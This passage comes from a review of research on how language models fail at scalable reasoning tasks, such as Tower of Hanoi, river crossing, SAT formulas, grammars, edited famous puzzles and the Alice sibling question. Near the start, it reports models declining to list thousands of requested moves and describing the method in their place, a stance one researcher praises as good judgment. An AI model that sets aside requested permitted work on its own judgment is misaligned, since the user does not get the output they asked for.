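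A simulator that checks only the list scores all these answers zero, just as it would a list with an illegal move. Refusals would also explain why the models wrote less reasoning near the collapse, since a model that isn't going to work through a thousand moves has less to write. Chan regards refusing as good judgment and suggests that it comes from training on programming tasks, where working through an algorithm by hand is seldom the best approach.

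It's unclear how many refusals the published scores include, because Shojaee and colleagues discarded answers that did not follow the requested format. R1's 18.2% can't be a share of 25 answers, because each would count for 4 percentage points. It matches 4 out of 22, so they may have discarded three answers at that size. They would probably also have discarded an answer that explained the method but didn't list the moves, but they would have kept one like Claude's, which ended with a careless list, and counted it as a failure.

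Refusals can't explain the whole collapse, since models were already failing at 7 or 8 disks. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time from the current position, so that no answer had to be long. The model still failed consistently from about 8 disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They began to struggle at 4 disks and often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

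However, asking for a few moves at a time adds a new task. A model that starts in the middle must first work out the next move from the positions of the disks, instead of following the pattern from the beginning. The rerun therefore rules out answer length as the only cause, but it doesn't isolate the ability to carry out a known procedure.

### Writing a program and working by hand

Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 did so with "very high accuracy", in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics. The program needs only a few lines:

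```
solve(n, from, to, spare):
    if n > 0:
        solve(n - 1, from, spare, to)
        move disk n from "from" to "to"
        solve(n - 1, spare, to, from)
```

Clearly, the models can produce the procedure, but they may have memorized it rather than worked it out, because it is a standard textbook program and their training data must contain many copies. Shojaee and colleagues give this as their reason for not allowing tools. They compare the test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, even though software could do it instantly.

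Carrying out the procedure is a separate ability. Srivastava and colleagues published a failed attempt at 7 disks by Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. After 22 correct moves, the model tried to move disk 5 from peg A to peg C, although in the shortest solution that disk had already moved there at move 16. It then made more illegal moves and marked the puzzle as solved at move 63, which would be the right number of moves for 6 disks, but 7 disks need 127.

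To test execution directly, Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt, but accuracy did not improve. Chan argues that this is because the models already knew the Tower of Hanoi algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the same thing happened with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar. But the algorithm they supplied for Checker Jumping tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends. Doing that by hand is a long search, so this test doesn't show that models fail when they only have to follow a fixed series of steps.

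The two sides disagree most about whether working by hand matters. Chan accepts that no language model of the time could write out 32,767 moves, and admits to being almost certainly unable to write out 1,023 without a mistake, but argues that a sensible person would write a script, and so would these models. Shojaee and colleagues reply that a model needs the same step-by-step reliability to write complex code or coordinate several tools. Dai and Fan's results count against this reply, at least in its general form, because successive Claude Opus models got better at long tasks without getting better at counting.

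### Reruns with a repaired design

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) removes two of the problems. Its puzzles always have 10 disks but require only the first c moves, so c can increase gradually and the answer never has to be long. The disks are also labelled in random order, so a model can't recite a memorised solution. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew. The shape of the failure curve matched a model in which small random errors accumulate, and the paper takes this as evidence against a breakdown in reasoning.

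If small errors cause the collapse, checking every move should prevent it. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They gave each move to a separate call of a language model, repeated the call until one answer was clearly ahead of the others, and discarded suspicious replies.

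Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that this method works less well on Checker Jumping. They gave the models the best strategy for both puzzles and banned tools, so the models only had to carry out the steps. On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini made a mistake on at most 8% of attempts at any step, and a vote easily corrects errors that rare. On Checker Jumping, most steps were just as easy, but a few went wrong more than half the time, so voting on them only confirms the wrong answer.

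The total number of moves can't explain the difference. Checker Jumping with 15 checkers a side takes 255 moves, the same as Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks. Larger instances weren't always harder, either. With voting, GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort completed 96% of its attempts at 16 checkers a side but 20% at 13. The hard steps also differed from model to model, so they aren't simply the hardest parts of the puzzle.

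Pushkin and Abbé address this by having the model look further ahead when its answers for a step disagree. The model writes out eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, and the vote counts the moves these longer answers give for the disputed step. With 13 checkers a side, this raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 20% to 100% and o4-mini's from 0% to 76%. With 17 a side, which takes 323 moves, GPT-5.2 still completed 80% of its attempts.

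Without such support, the models tested in 2026 reruns still fail as puzzles grow. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026). Accuracy was high on small instances and often fell by more than 50% beyond some size. They interpret an abrupt drop as a sign that models rely on rough heuristics instead of algorithms. On Tower of Hanoi, though, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a small, constant error rate per move would produce a steep drop. No published rerun appears to cover the leading models of late 2026.

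### How much a solver helps

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) measured when models should hand a task to a tool. In the main task, a model must put 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours. For example, to turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, it swaps the first two items and then the last two. The size setting is depth, the smallest number of swaps needed, which ranges from 1 to 60. Any list of swaps that produces the right order counts as correct.

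They tested twelve models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Opus 4.5, with 5,000 instances for each model and condition. The table gives the results for instances that need more than 20 swaps.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Unaided reasoning | 17% to 42% correct |
| Encouragement to reason at length | 0.6 to 1.2 points higher |
| Being told the smallest number of swaps | 3.6 to 6.9 points higher |
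| Training on solutions of the best length (one model) | 0.9 points higher |
| Access to an exact solver | 76% to 94% correct |

The deterministic horizon is the depth at which unaided accuracy falls to 50%. It ranged from 19 swaps for Qwen-2.5-7B to 31 for o3-mini, with GPT-4o at 22 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 27. Without the solver, GPT-4o's accuracy was 78% at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and below 10% past depth 50. With the solver, its accuracy fell only from 94% to 82% over the whole range of depths.

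The solver gave better results at every depth, so a tool helps even before the horizon is reached. Guo and colleagues call a tool necessary when unaided accuracy falls below the level the user requires. If the user requires 95% instead of 50%, their formula puts GPT-4o's horizon at about 2 swaps.

The solver finds the whole answer, so the model only has to pass on the problem and copy out the result. Even so, 6% to 24% of the answers were wrong, mostly because of mistakes in formatting or copying. Guo and colleagues point out that the benefit measured here is the largest a tool could bring, since real tools make errors. They report similar gains on tasks drawn from software repair, web navigation and database queries, but programmers rarely have an exact solver for finding bugs. The experiment also doesn't test whether a model can write the solver itself, as Lawsen's models did.

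The figure of 19 to 31 steps doesn't carry over to other tasks. R1 and o3-mini, with horizons of 29 and 31 swaps here, solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves. Some of the drop at greater depths may also come from having more items to track. Eight items never need more than 28 swaps, so every deeper instance has 12 or 16.

Guo and colleagues argue that the limit comes from the models' design, mainly because training barely helped. But they trained only Llama-3.1-8B, on 5,000 examples, and acknowledge that testing the claim requires larger models and more data.

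### Checks before blaming the model

Some of the flaws in the original experiment would have been easy to catch. A river crossing with six pairs has at most 8,192 arrangements of people and boat. A short program can check them all in under a second and find that no safe route leads to the other side. A generator should run such a solver on every instance, unless it builds the problem from a known solution.

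The reasoning and the answer must also fit within the model's output limit. Researchers can estimate the length before the test, as Srivastava and colleagues do, or ask for only part of the solution. They should record where the first wrong move occurs, since the limit can't have caused a mistake that the model made before reaching it.

A scorer has to test for what the request specifies. Lawsen noticed that the Blocks World request specified the smallest number of moves, while the simulator accepted any valid solution. Finding the shortest solution is far harder than finding a valid one, so a model that followed the request would have attempted a harder problem than the one being scored. The request printed in the later version no longer requires the minimum.

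Finally, researchers need to keep separate counts of wrong moves, refusals, answers cut off by the limit and answers in the wrong format, including any that a filter removes. A program can sort most of them, but someone has to read a sample of the answers. Chan, for example, learned why Claude's reasoning became shorter by reading what it had written.

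## Logic problems whose size and structure can be varied separately

In the river-crossing puzzle, the number of pairs sets the size, while the boat's capacity changes the structure, or how the parts of the puzzle constrain one another. Logic problems let researchers study size and structure separately, because a program can generate many problems of equal length whose statements connect in different ways and still compute every answer.

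### Deciding whether two items are equal

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, used the equivalence class problem. A model reads a list of statements that certain items are equal, and must say whether two of the items must then be equal. For example:

> a = b, c = d, b = e, d = f
>
> Is a equal to f?

A solver can start with a group containing only a, then keep adding every item that a statement connects to the group. This adds b, then e, and then nothing else. Since f is not in the group, the answer is no.

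Adding the statement "e = c" changes the answer to yes, because a chain of five links now connects a to f (a = b = e = c = d = f). Adding "b = f" as well shortens the chain to two links (a = b = f). The question is therefore easier with the third list than with the second, even though the third list has the most statements.

The generator has two settings. The number of items is n, and p is the probability that the list contains a statement about any given pair. With n fixed, changing p changes how the items connect. For 144 items, which form 10,296 pairs, it works like this:

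- Well below p = 1/n, or about 0.007, most items have no links or belong to tiny groups. The answer is nearly always no.
- Near 1/n, each item has about one link on average and the list has about 72 statements. A large group begins to form, and the chains between its members are at their longest.
- Near p = ln n/(n − 1), or about 0.035, each item has about five links and the list has about 358 statements. Nearly all the items belong to one group, and a typical chain has only about three links.
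- At higher values, the chains get shorter still. At p = 1, every pair has its own statement.

The hardest problems should therefore lie between or near the two thresholds, and they did. The table gives each model's highest error rate at any value of p, for 144 items.

| Model | Reasoning | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | off | over 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | off | about 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | on | about 3.4% |
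| DeepSeek-V3.2 | on | about 1% |
| GPT-5-mini | on | about 1% |

With reasoning off, DeepSeek-V3.2 made most of its errors near the upper threshold. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the chaos of the problem there, but their figures suggest more simply that the model makes more errors when the chain of statements linking the two items is longer. It was wrong about 4% of the time when one statement linked them directly, 58% when the chain had two links and 85% when it had three. Any chain makes the two items equal, so the right answer in every case is yes and every error is a "no". Zheng and colleagues call the errors on longer chains near-random, but random answers would be wrong only half the time.

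The model apparently tends to answer no unless it finds a direct statement that a pair is equal. This causes the most errors near p = 0.035, where nearly all pairs are equal but only 3.5% are directly stated to be. Errors remained there even with five attempts per question, although five random guesses at a yes-or-no question would include the right answer 97% of the time.

R1's errors peaked at values of p closer to 1/n, where the chains are longest. Its error rate rose from about 0.04% for chains of three links to 0.78% for chains of seven. A fixed chance of error at each link would have raised it only to about 0.09%. Chains of seven links occur mostly in sparse lists, where a solver may also have to follow many dead ends, so the length of the chain may not be the only cause. With 200 items, an R1 model answered more than 10% of questions wrong at the worst values of p, even when it answered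 only one question about each list.

Zheng and colleagues also varied the prompt given to DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning off. Explaining the rules of equality made no difference, and worked examples helped little if at all. Describing the items as points in a graph and asking whether two points were connected noticeably lowered the error rate, although the logic was the same.

### The hardest region of random formulas

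Satisfiability problems also have a narrow hard region between two easy ones. The solver must decide whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. The evaluation task in Google DeepMind's suite instead supplied four assignments to choose from. In 3-SAT, the formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the solver must satisfy all of them at once.

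A solver soon finds a solution to a random formula with few clauses, because many solutions exist, and soon runs into a contradiction in a formula with very many. The hardest formulas have about 4.26 clauses per variable, or about 320 clauses for 75 variables. Around this ratio, the chance that a solution exists drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and a solver may have to search for a long time. In 2-SAT, where each clause has two parts, the same drop occurs at a ratio of 1, but a fast general method easily solves even the formulas near that ratio.

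Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, gave language models 3-SAT formulas with 75 variables and clause-to-variable ratios from 3.5 to 5.5. A conventional solver needed the most computation near 4.26, as expected. Most of the language models did well at 3.5 but got steadily worse as the ratio rose, and did not recover at high ratios. They called nearly every formula satisfiable, which is usually right at 3.5 and almost always wrong at 5. If the test had stopped at 4.5, their falling accuracy could easily have been mistaken for an effect of the hard region near 4.26.

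Zhang and colleagues removed the benefit of this habit by pairing each unsatisfiable formula with a satisfiable one that differed by a single small edit. A model gets credit only if it is right about both, so always answering "satisfiable" scores zero and guessing scores 25%. GPT-5 scored 79% on 3-SAT pairs with 25 variables and 35% on those with 50, though only about a fifth of the 50-variable runs finished before timing out. It still did well on 2-SAT pairs with 50 variables, but the 3-SAT formulas had 3.5 to 4 clauses per variable, so they may also have been longer.

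*Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) controlled for length more carefully by using two kinds of unsatisfiable formula with nearly the same number of variables and clauses. A conventional solver hit up to 51 times as many dead ends on one kind as on the other. If language models had the same difficulties as the solver, they should have done better on the kind the solver found easier. Llama 3.3 did better on it by 20 percentage points and Mistral Large 3 by 17, but Llama 4 did worse by 32.

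This result is weaker than it looks. The 51-fold gap appeared only in the largest formulas, and Verma tested the language models on smaller ones, where the gap was narrower. None of the three models scored above 53% on either kind of formula, and random guessing would score 50%, so their scores are little evidence of which kind would be harder for a model that can solve them.

### Five families of 2-SAT formulas

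Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, built their formulas from chosen structures instead of drawing them at random. They used 2-SAT because each clause works as a pair of if-then rules. "Room 1 is dark or room 2 is lit" means that if room 1 is lit, so is room 2, and that if room 2 is dark, so is room 1. A formula has no solution exactly when such rules lead from some statement to its opposite and back again. The smallest settings produce instances like this:

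> Room 1 is dark or room 2 is lit.
> Room 2 is dark or room 1 is dark.
> Room 1 is lit or room 3 is lit.
> Room 3 is dark or room 1 is lit.

If room 1 is lit, room 2 must be lit, which means room 1 must be dark. If room 1 is dark, room 3 must be lit, which means room 1 must be lit. So no arrangement works.

The generator can lengthen either half of this loop. It can also build four other families of formula, each with its own settings.

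| Family | What the generator builds | Structural setting | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implication cycle | A loop of rules with no solution, as above | How evenly the loop divides into its two halves | Lowest for even halves at 75 clauses, with no consistent effect at other sizes |
| Equivalence core | Some free variables, and others that must copy or reverse one of them | Ratio of free variables to the others | Lower with more free variables |
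| Backbone | Some variables with forced values, and simple clauses about the rest | Share of variables with forced values | About 10 points lower at the highest setting than at the lowest |
| Monotone bridge | One group of clauses that favours "true", another that favours "false", and one clause that connects them | Relative size of the groups; number of variables; position of the connecting clause | Lowest for groups of equal size and for middling numbers of variables; the position made no clear difference |
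| Repeated copies | A formula and a copy of it with new names | Number and arrangement of copies | A copy was about as hard as the same number of new clauses |

The result for the implication cycle is the opposite of what Es-sebbani and colleagues expected when they designed it. They thought uneven loops would be hardest because one half is very long, but they now suggest that the short half gives a model an easy place to start.

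Each formula came in six fixed wordings, about rooms, doors, teams and so on. The main results cover seven downloadable models, with ten formulas at each size and all the structural settings in the middle of their range. The table shows three of the models on formulas with 50 clauses. The model had to give a solution that satisfied every clause, except for the implication cycle, where it only had to recognise that no solution exists.

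| Family, at 50 clauses | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 98% | 77% | 77% |
| Monotone bridge | 83% | 62% | 58% |
| Implication cycle | 57% | 82% | 40% |
| Equivalence core | 8% | 8% | 2% |

The number of clauses is therefore a poor guide to difficulty unless the formulas come from the same family. GPT-OSS-120B solved 83% of backbone formulas with 100 clauses and 83% of monotone bridges with 50. The order of difficulty also depends on the model. Qwen3-Next-80B did best on the implication cycle, while GPT-OSS-120B did much worse there than on the two families above it. Each entry covers only ten formulas, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 98% and 57% is large.

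The scores for the equivalence core need checking. A solver can choose any values for the free variables and then copy or reverse them. A model that solves nearly every backbone formula of the same length should be able to do this. In the reasoning that Es-sebbani and colleagues read, the models identified the equivalences correctly. One possible cause of the low scores is that the generator can create a free variable that no other variable copies or reverses. Such a variable appears in no clause, so it is not in the formula the model receives. If the marking program still requires a value for that variable, it will reject correct solutions, and more often in formulas with more free variables, where accuracy was lowest. Reading a few rejected solutions would show whether this happened.

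Asking for a solution also shows when a model is only guessing that one exists. Llama-3.3-70B correctly called every monotone-bridge formula with 100 clauses satisfiable, but gave a valid solution for only 1.7% of them. It also called 88% of the unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable. The output limit affected some other scores. Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored zero on implication cycles with 50 clauses or more, but across the tests 30% of its answers reached the limit and were counted as wrong.

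### Changing the presentation but not the logic

The six fixed wordings gave similar results, whether a formula was about rooms or party guests. Es-sebbani and colleagues then had a language model rewrite each clause as a short passage in a detective, spy or heist story. Accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points, and detective stories were the hardest.

Some of this drop may come from faulty stories. A second check by a language model confirmed that each passage was about the right two characters or objects and described them correctly, but it didn't confirm that the passage still meant "at least one of these is true". A reader could take some passages to mean "exactly one" or "both", which would change the problem. Even if only 1% of the passages were wrong, about 40% of the stories with 50 clauses would contain at least one mistake. The stories are also much longer than the fixed wordings,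 so this comparison changes the amount of text as well as its style.

Shuffling the clauses is a cleaner test because it adds no text and can't change the answer. It affected accuracy in all the families tested, generally making formulas harder but making the equivalence core easier. Es-sebbani and colleagues suggest that, before shuffling, neighbouring clauses in the equivalence core had led models to settle on a wrong pattern early.

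Irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy in every family except the implication cycle, where they had no clear effect. For the equivalence core, a problem with 20 relevant and 30 irrelevant clauses could be easier than one with 50 relevant clauses, though both had the same length.

Verma found a larger effect with five pigeonhole formulas, which encode the impossible task of fitting pigeons into too few holes with one pigeon per hole. Llama 3.3 correctly called all five unsatisfiable in their standard form, but it was right only 7% of the time after Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the text. Llama 4 was wrong on all five standard versions and nearly all the altered ones.

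Pigeonhole formulas are standard textbook examples, so Llama 3.3 may have recognised them instead of working them out. In a separate test, it wrongly rejected 19% of satisfiable formulas that looked like pigeonhole problems, compared with 2% of random formulas of the same size. That fits the explanation, though the model did not reject most of the lookalikes.

### Grammar size and string length

Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RELIC*, varied two kinds of size separately. Their generator writes a grammar, which is a set of rules for building strings of symbols, and the model must decide whether the rules can produce a given string. A tiny grammar might be:

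> S → A B
> B → A C
> A → red
> C → blue

Starting from S, the rules can produce "red red blue" but not "red blue red".

With a standard method, the work grows in proportion to the number of rules multiplied by the cube of the string's length. Doubling the number of rules doubles the work, and doubling the string's length multiplies it by eight. The test used 200 grammars with up to 500 rules that combine symbols, and strings of up to 50 symbols.

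Petty and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025. Guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average accuracy, at 70%, while GPT-4.1-mini scored 63% and o4-mini 59%. Several models did well on small grammars and short strings. Accuracy dropped fastest as strings grew from about 5 to 15 symbols, and every model scored close to 50% on the largest grammars.

Accuracy varied widely even among grammars of similar size, especially for the better models. Most models also tended to do worse on the same grammars. Something other than the number of rules must make those grammars difficult, and a plot of failure rate against grammar size would hide this effect by averaging over grammars of similar size.

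The amount of reasoning peaked at around a tenth of the output limit and then shrank as the strings grew, much as it did in Apple's puzzle experiment. As their answers got shorter, the GPT-4.1 models, whose working is visible, increasingly stopped applying the rules and judged strings by irrelevant features, such as their length. Petty and colleagues infer that o3 and o4-mini do the same, but OpenAI hides those models' reasoning, so the only evidence is that they also wrote less.

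### How far newer models move the curve

In the equivalence class problem, turning on reasoning in DeepSeek-V3.2 cut its worst error rate from over 90% to about 1%. The error rate then stayed nearly flat up to 144 items, although it might still rise with larger lists. *JustLogic* (2025), a generated test of deductive arguments, shows a similar change now that its results include newer models. As the arguments grew, o1-mini's accuracy fell steeply while GPT-5.5's stayed almost flat.

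*JustLogic* counts both the total number of steps in an argument and the number in its longest chain, which averaged 4.67 in seven-step arguments. With the total fixed, the length of the longest chain made no reliable difference to accuracy in any of 42 comparisons. So changing the structure of a problem doesn't always change its difficulty, at least not by enough to show up in a test of this size.

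Newer models are also much better at writing proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on 400 logic problems. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 99% of them, while GPT-4o proved 15%. These scores come from a checker that allows small slips in notation. Under strict marking, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 93% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 94% to 60%, so changing the marking rule can affect results almost as much as changing the model.

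The problems are also easier than the length of their formulas suggests. The median problem has three variables, so it has only eight possible assignments of true and false, however long its formulas are. Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore consider the number of variables a better guide to difficulty than the length of the text.

In a separate task, models had to find the first error in a finished proof. The accuracy of the ten best models fell only gradually as the proofs grew to about 50 lines, and the best model stayed above 80% at every length. Longer proofs are not necessarily much harder to check, because checking takes one pass through the steps, while writing a proof requires a search.

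The best models did struggle with a harder version of the checking task, in which proofs ran to hundreds of lines and had more assumptions nested inside one another. Because that version increases length and nesting together, we can't tell which caused the difficulty. A generator that varied each while holding the other fixed could separate their effects.

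## Easy questions made by rewording instead of by size

Generators find failures by making problems longer or changing how their parts connect. Three other tests find failures in short problems without making them longer. One uses famous puzzles edited to be trivial, another changes only the numbers in a two-sentence question about a family, and the newest uses everyday questions, each written in four versions and asked several times.

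### Famous puzzles with the difficulty removed

Alongside their generated tasks, Malek and colleagues collected 97 logic puzzles and brainteasers that appear on many websites. They then made an unpuzzle from each one, changing as little of the text as possible. One of the originals goes roughly like this:

> An island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

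The answer is no. Each meeting takes one chameleon from each of two colours and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two colours either stays the same or changes by 3. If all the chameleons ended up the same colour, the other two colours would have none left, so the difference between them would be 0. The differences at the start are 2, 2 and 4, and changes of 3 can't turn any of these into 0.

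The unpuzzle changes 13 to 15:

> An island has 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

Now the answer is yes, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and all of them turn maroon.

o1 answered yes, but not for that reason. It started on the proof for the original puzzle, using a quantity that no meeting can change, and found that this quantity was the same for the starting island and an all-maroon one. It concluded that the chameleons could all turn maroon. But this only means that the usual proof of impossibility fails. o1 never gave a series of meetings that would work.

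For 64 of the unpuzzles, Malek and colleagues also wrote a version with the same logic but a new story. In the new chameleon story, 31 people support Spurs, 31 support Arsenal and 49 support Chelsea, and whenever supporters of two different teams meet, both switch to the third. If a model fails the unpuzzle but solves the new story, it probably failed because it had memorized the famous text. The table gives the scores on all 97 pairs and on these 64.

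| Model | 97 puzzles | 97 unpuzzles | 64 puzzles | 64 unpuzzles | 64 reworded unpuzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 72% | 55% | 66% |
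| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 73% | 75% | 80% |

On the full set, every model did worse on the easy version. The gap was 13.4 percentage points for o3 and 61.9 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Leaked test problems usually raise a model's score, but here familiarity lowered it. When a puzzle appears many times in the training data with the same solution, the model is likely to give that solution to a nearly identical puzzle.

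The answers support this explanation. Four people marked them and noted any assumptions or steps that belonged to the original puzzle. They found such material in 38 of o1's 97 answers and 80 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's. o1 got 39 unpuzzles wrong, and 32 of those answers contained material from the original, including 22 that gave almost exactly the original's solution. The markers left out o3 and R1, which often returned only a final answer.

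Some of these answers may be more sensible than they look. A reader who knows the chameleon puzzle could take the second 15 for a typo and answer the question the writer probably meant. But a careful reader would mention the change, and the models sometimes didn't.

The reworded versions are a more direct test of memorization. All nine models tested this way did better on them than on the unpuzzles, by between 5 points (o3) and 19 (GPT-4o). Five points is only about three questions, which could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for an improvement in all nine models, though they all answered the same questions, so their results aren't independent.

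o1 still missed 41% of the reworded questions, so memory of the wording can't explain all the errors. It may have recognised some of the puzzles in their new settings, since the football story closely follows the chameleon one. Other questions may be less obvious than their writers intended. A set of equally trivial questions that don't come from famous puzzles would help separate these causes.

The scores on the 64 questions don't match those on the full set. In the main results, o3 solved 85 of the 97 puzzles. If it solved 73% of these 64, or 47, it would need 38 right answers from the other 33 puzzles. The two sets of results must therefore come from different answers or different marking. Malek and colleagues chose these 64 questions because a program could mark them, and the program may have rejected some correct answers. The comparison between the unpuzzles and their reworded versions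 is still fair if the program treated both alike. But o3 did no worse on the unpuzzles than on the puzzles in this set of 64, so the evidence that memorization harmed the newest model tested is much weaker than for the older models.

A generator would probably miss this kind of failure. It draws names and numbers at random, so its problems seldom resemble a text that a model has seen hundreds of times. In Chan's rerun of the river-crossing puzzle, recall helped, as familiar names improved the models' answers. The unpuzzles show that recall can also hurt, even when rewording has made the problem easier, whereas a size setting can only make a problem longer or shorter.

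But reworded questions require a lot of hand labour. Someone has to find an edit that makes each puzzle trivial without making it ambiguous, and people have to mark the answers that describe a strategy. The supply of famous puzzles is limited, and with 97 questions the margin of error is up to 10 percentage points either way. The whole set is also public, so a developer could train a model on it, and Malek and colleagues could not then generate a new set by changing a random seed.

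### A family question with changing numbers

Models can also fail an easy question that isn't based on a famous puzzle. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, used questions like this one:

> Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

The answer is 7, because Alice is also her brother's sister. (The question assumes that all the children have the same parents.)

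This problem generator picks the number of brothers, N, and sisters, M, each at most 7, and inserts them into a fixed text. The solver computes M + 1. Changing N or M never adds a step, so the generator has no size setting against which to plot a model's failures. A model that understands the question should do equally well on every instance. If its accuracy varies between instances by more than chance would explain, some detail that should be irrelevant must be affecting it.

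Nezhurina and colleagues chose four pairs of numbers and tested each pair at least 30 times with every model and prompt style. One style asked the model to think carefully, and another allowed only a number as the answer. GPT-4's accuracy was close to zero on one pair and close to 100% on another, whichever style they used. GPT-4 made 60 attempts at each pair, so the margin of error was at most 13 points either way, which is too small for chance to explain the difference.

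GPT-4 averaged 48% over the four pairs, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4o 59%. Most of the other models, none of which had reasoning training, scored below 40%, and several never got the answer right.

GPT-4 was nearly always right on one version of the question and nearly always wrong on another, although its average of 48% would suggest that it was right about half the time on any version. Most of the generator experiments could not have revealed this, because they draw a new instance each time and report the average. To find it, a researcher has to repeat each instance many times and score each one separately.

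Three control questions helped to narrow down the cause. They kept the sentence about Alice's brothers and sisters but asked something simpler:

- How many brothers does Alice's sister have? (N)
- How many siblings does Alice have? (N + M)
- How many girls are there in total? (M + 1)

Models that had almost always failed the original question did well on these controls, and their accuracy varied much less from one pair of numbers to another. The last control has the same answer as the original. The models could therefore read the numbers, add them and recognise that Alice is a girl, but they did not reliably look at the family from the brother's position and count Alice among his sisters.

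The four versions are equally hard for anyone who reasons correctly, but they may not be for a model that uses a faulty shortcut. If Alice has 4 brothers and 3 sisters, a model that repeats the number of brothers will give the right answer, 4. Nezhurina and colleagues found similar lucky answers among the weaker models, and read the responses so they could mark such answers wrong. The better models usually reasoned correctly when they answered correctly, so luck doesn't explain GPT-4's swings. The numbers somehow affected whether it reasoned correctly.

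On the versions that were hard for a model, it often gave the same wrong number. A majority vote over several attempts would therefore select a wrong answer, as it did on the worst steps of Checker Jumping.

#### Learning the question without learning the skill

Nezhurina and colleagues published the Alice question in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, answered all four versions almost perfectly, even when Bob replaced Alice. Its accuracy fell sharply on an unpublished version that mentioned both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original question was in its training data.

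To find out whether training on the question could produce this pattern, they trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small downloadable model, on examples made from the Alice template. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most of the original versions. It also did well on the version with Bob alone, but still did badly on the version with both children.

This experiment shows that contamination can produce the pattern, but not that it did so in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The question was published only about a month before the model's release, which left little time for it to enter the training data. The version with two named children may also simply be harder for a model.

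#### Reasoning models on newer versions

To test reasoning models, Nezhurina and colleagues excluded the versions that might have leaked into training data. They used one about male and female friends, with an added sentence to remove any ambiguity, and two longer ones about extended families and colleagues. Reasoning models did much better on average than conventional ones, but most still scored very differently on versions that differed only in their numbers. o1-preview and o3-mini varied much less and averaged above 70%. Their training data is secret, so contamination is possible for them too.

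Models' results on the friends question had little connection with their scores on much harder tests. The table compares these results with scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for strong secondary-school students.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Friends question |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 52.9% |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 69.0% | 7.0% |
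| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 0.3% |

The last model solved almost three quarters of the contest problems and almost none of the friends questions. A score that close to zero suggests that the model makes the same mistake every time, such as leaving out the same person. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

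Nezhurina and colleagues argue that their method identifies the cause of a failure more clearly than a test like Apple's Tower of Hanoi, where harder puzzles need longer solutions. Their original question takes only one step to answer, so a wrong answer can't be explained by an output limit or by small errors adding up. They say a key limitation is that their questions lack variety, and suggest generating many more kinds of question automatically. With N and M between 1 and 7, the original template has only 49 instances, and the main results cover four of them.

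### Everyday questions asked sixteen times

Google released a much broader test of this kind, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), on November 24, 2026. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into 136 families, each with a seed question and three close variants. One public question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. Another asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

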